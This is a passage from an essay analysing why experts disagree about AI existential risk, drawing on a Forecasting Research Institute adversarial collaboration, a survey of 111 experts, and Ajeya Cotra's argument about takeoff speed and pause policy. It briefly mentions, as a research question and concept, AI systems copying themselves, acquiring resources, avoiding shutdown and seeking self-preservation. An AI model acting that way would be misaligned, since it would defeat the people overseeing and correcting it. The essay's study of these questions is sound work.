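The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to testing this in an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in 2024, reports the views of 11 experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

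The groups gave similar odds that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with medians of 88% among the worried and 90% among the sceptics. So the 170-fold gap in their risk estimates can't come from doubts that such AI will exist this century. It could still come partly from disagreement about when it will arrive, since someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2080 could both answer 90%.

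The participants also looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Fast progress in the next few years would therefore change their views much less than many people in the timelines debate assume.

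When the institute extended the period to a thousand years, the two groups nearly agreed. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. This question covers more kinds of harm than the first, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Still, many of the sceptics seem to think AI could go very badly, but much later.

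Severin Field's survey, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), points to a different cause. The 111 AI experts who answered fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Neither view includes a timeline. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least worried experts knew the fewest such concepts. That doesn't show that learning the arguments makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to read them.

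Both studies measured beliefs about risk, not support for particular policies, and their samples were small. With 22 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.42 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so a moderate link between timelines and worry could easily have gone undetected.

Surveys offer weak evidence that people can want slower AI without expecting AGI soon. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public expected slower progress than the experts did. The samples and questions differed, so the same people may not hold both views.

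No published poll seems to report how strongly people's AGI timelines are related to their support for a specific policy. The MIT survey included a question about catastrophe before 2030, but Semafor's report on it doesn't break down the results by timeline. The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" don't show the relationship either, because nobody asked the signatories, or the colleagues who didn't sign, for a forecast.

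Such a poll wouldn't be hard to run. About 194 respondents would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, which would mean that timelines account for only 4% of the variation in support. The poll should also ask how dangerous people think AGI is and how quickly they think it would change the world. Otherwise, researchers might attribute to timelines the effects of other beliefs that tend to accompany them.

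### How soon AGI changes the world

Ajeya Cotra thinks the debate is "secretly still mostly about timelines", specifically how long AI will take to transform the world after AGI arrives. She observes in "Not all short timelines are created equal", a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, that even people who don't worry much about extinction now expect AGI within five or ten years, or think it already exists. She suspects that many of them expect the transformation to take a very long time after that.

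Cotra asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. On the "fast" view, physical technology changes little for some months while AI improves itself, and the resulting superintelligence then produces technology that would have taken people centuries. On the "slow" view, AI also has to automate factories and laboratories, so the change takes a few years. She thinks most sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or merely to avoid slowing down.

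The right policy depends heavily on how much AGI speeds up technological progress. If technology advances 1.2 times as fast after AGI, a six-month lead equals about seven months of progress at the pre-AGI pace. If it advances 10 times as fast, the lead equals five years of progress at that pace, and at 400 times it equals two centuries. Only in the last case could the leading country plausibly impose its will on everyone else.

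Her account explains several cases that AGI timelines alone can't. Prakash Narayanan expects self-improvement within a year but told Shapira he doesn't believe it is "that powerful". The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration expected very capable AI this century but saw little risk of catastrophe from it. Forecasters in METR's pilot survey mostly doubted that AI progress would suddenly accelerate, even when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers.

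Some of the apparent agreement on AGI may be an illusion, as Cotra recognises in a footnote. People who expect AGI in a year or two often mean a mild version of it. The milder the version, the longer the wait between it and superintelligence, so a person can seem to believe in a slow takeoff just because they count an earlier, milder system as AGI.

She is less persuasive about disagreements among people who already expect rapid change. Christiano, Lifland and Amodei all think AI could become overwhelmingly powerful within a few years, but they still disagree about whether to pause. A fast takeoff even strengthens the case for racing, because it makes a six-month lead more valuable. Takeoff speed also doesn't explain the position of Casper, who wants a pause because of who will control AI. People can use takeoff speed to judge how much is at stake, but they still need views on safety, China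 and corporate power to decide what to do.

Slow and fast takeoffs would also produce different warning signs. If takeoff is slow, people outside the AI companies should see robots, batteries and materials improving unusually quickly before AI can do all of science. If it is fast, they may see very little until AI is far beyond human ability. A government that waits for visible physical changes before acting is therefore relying on a slow takeoff, whatever it believes about when AGI will arrive.
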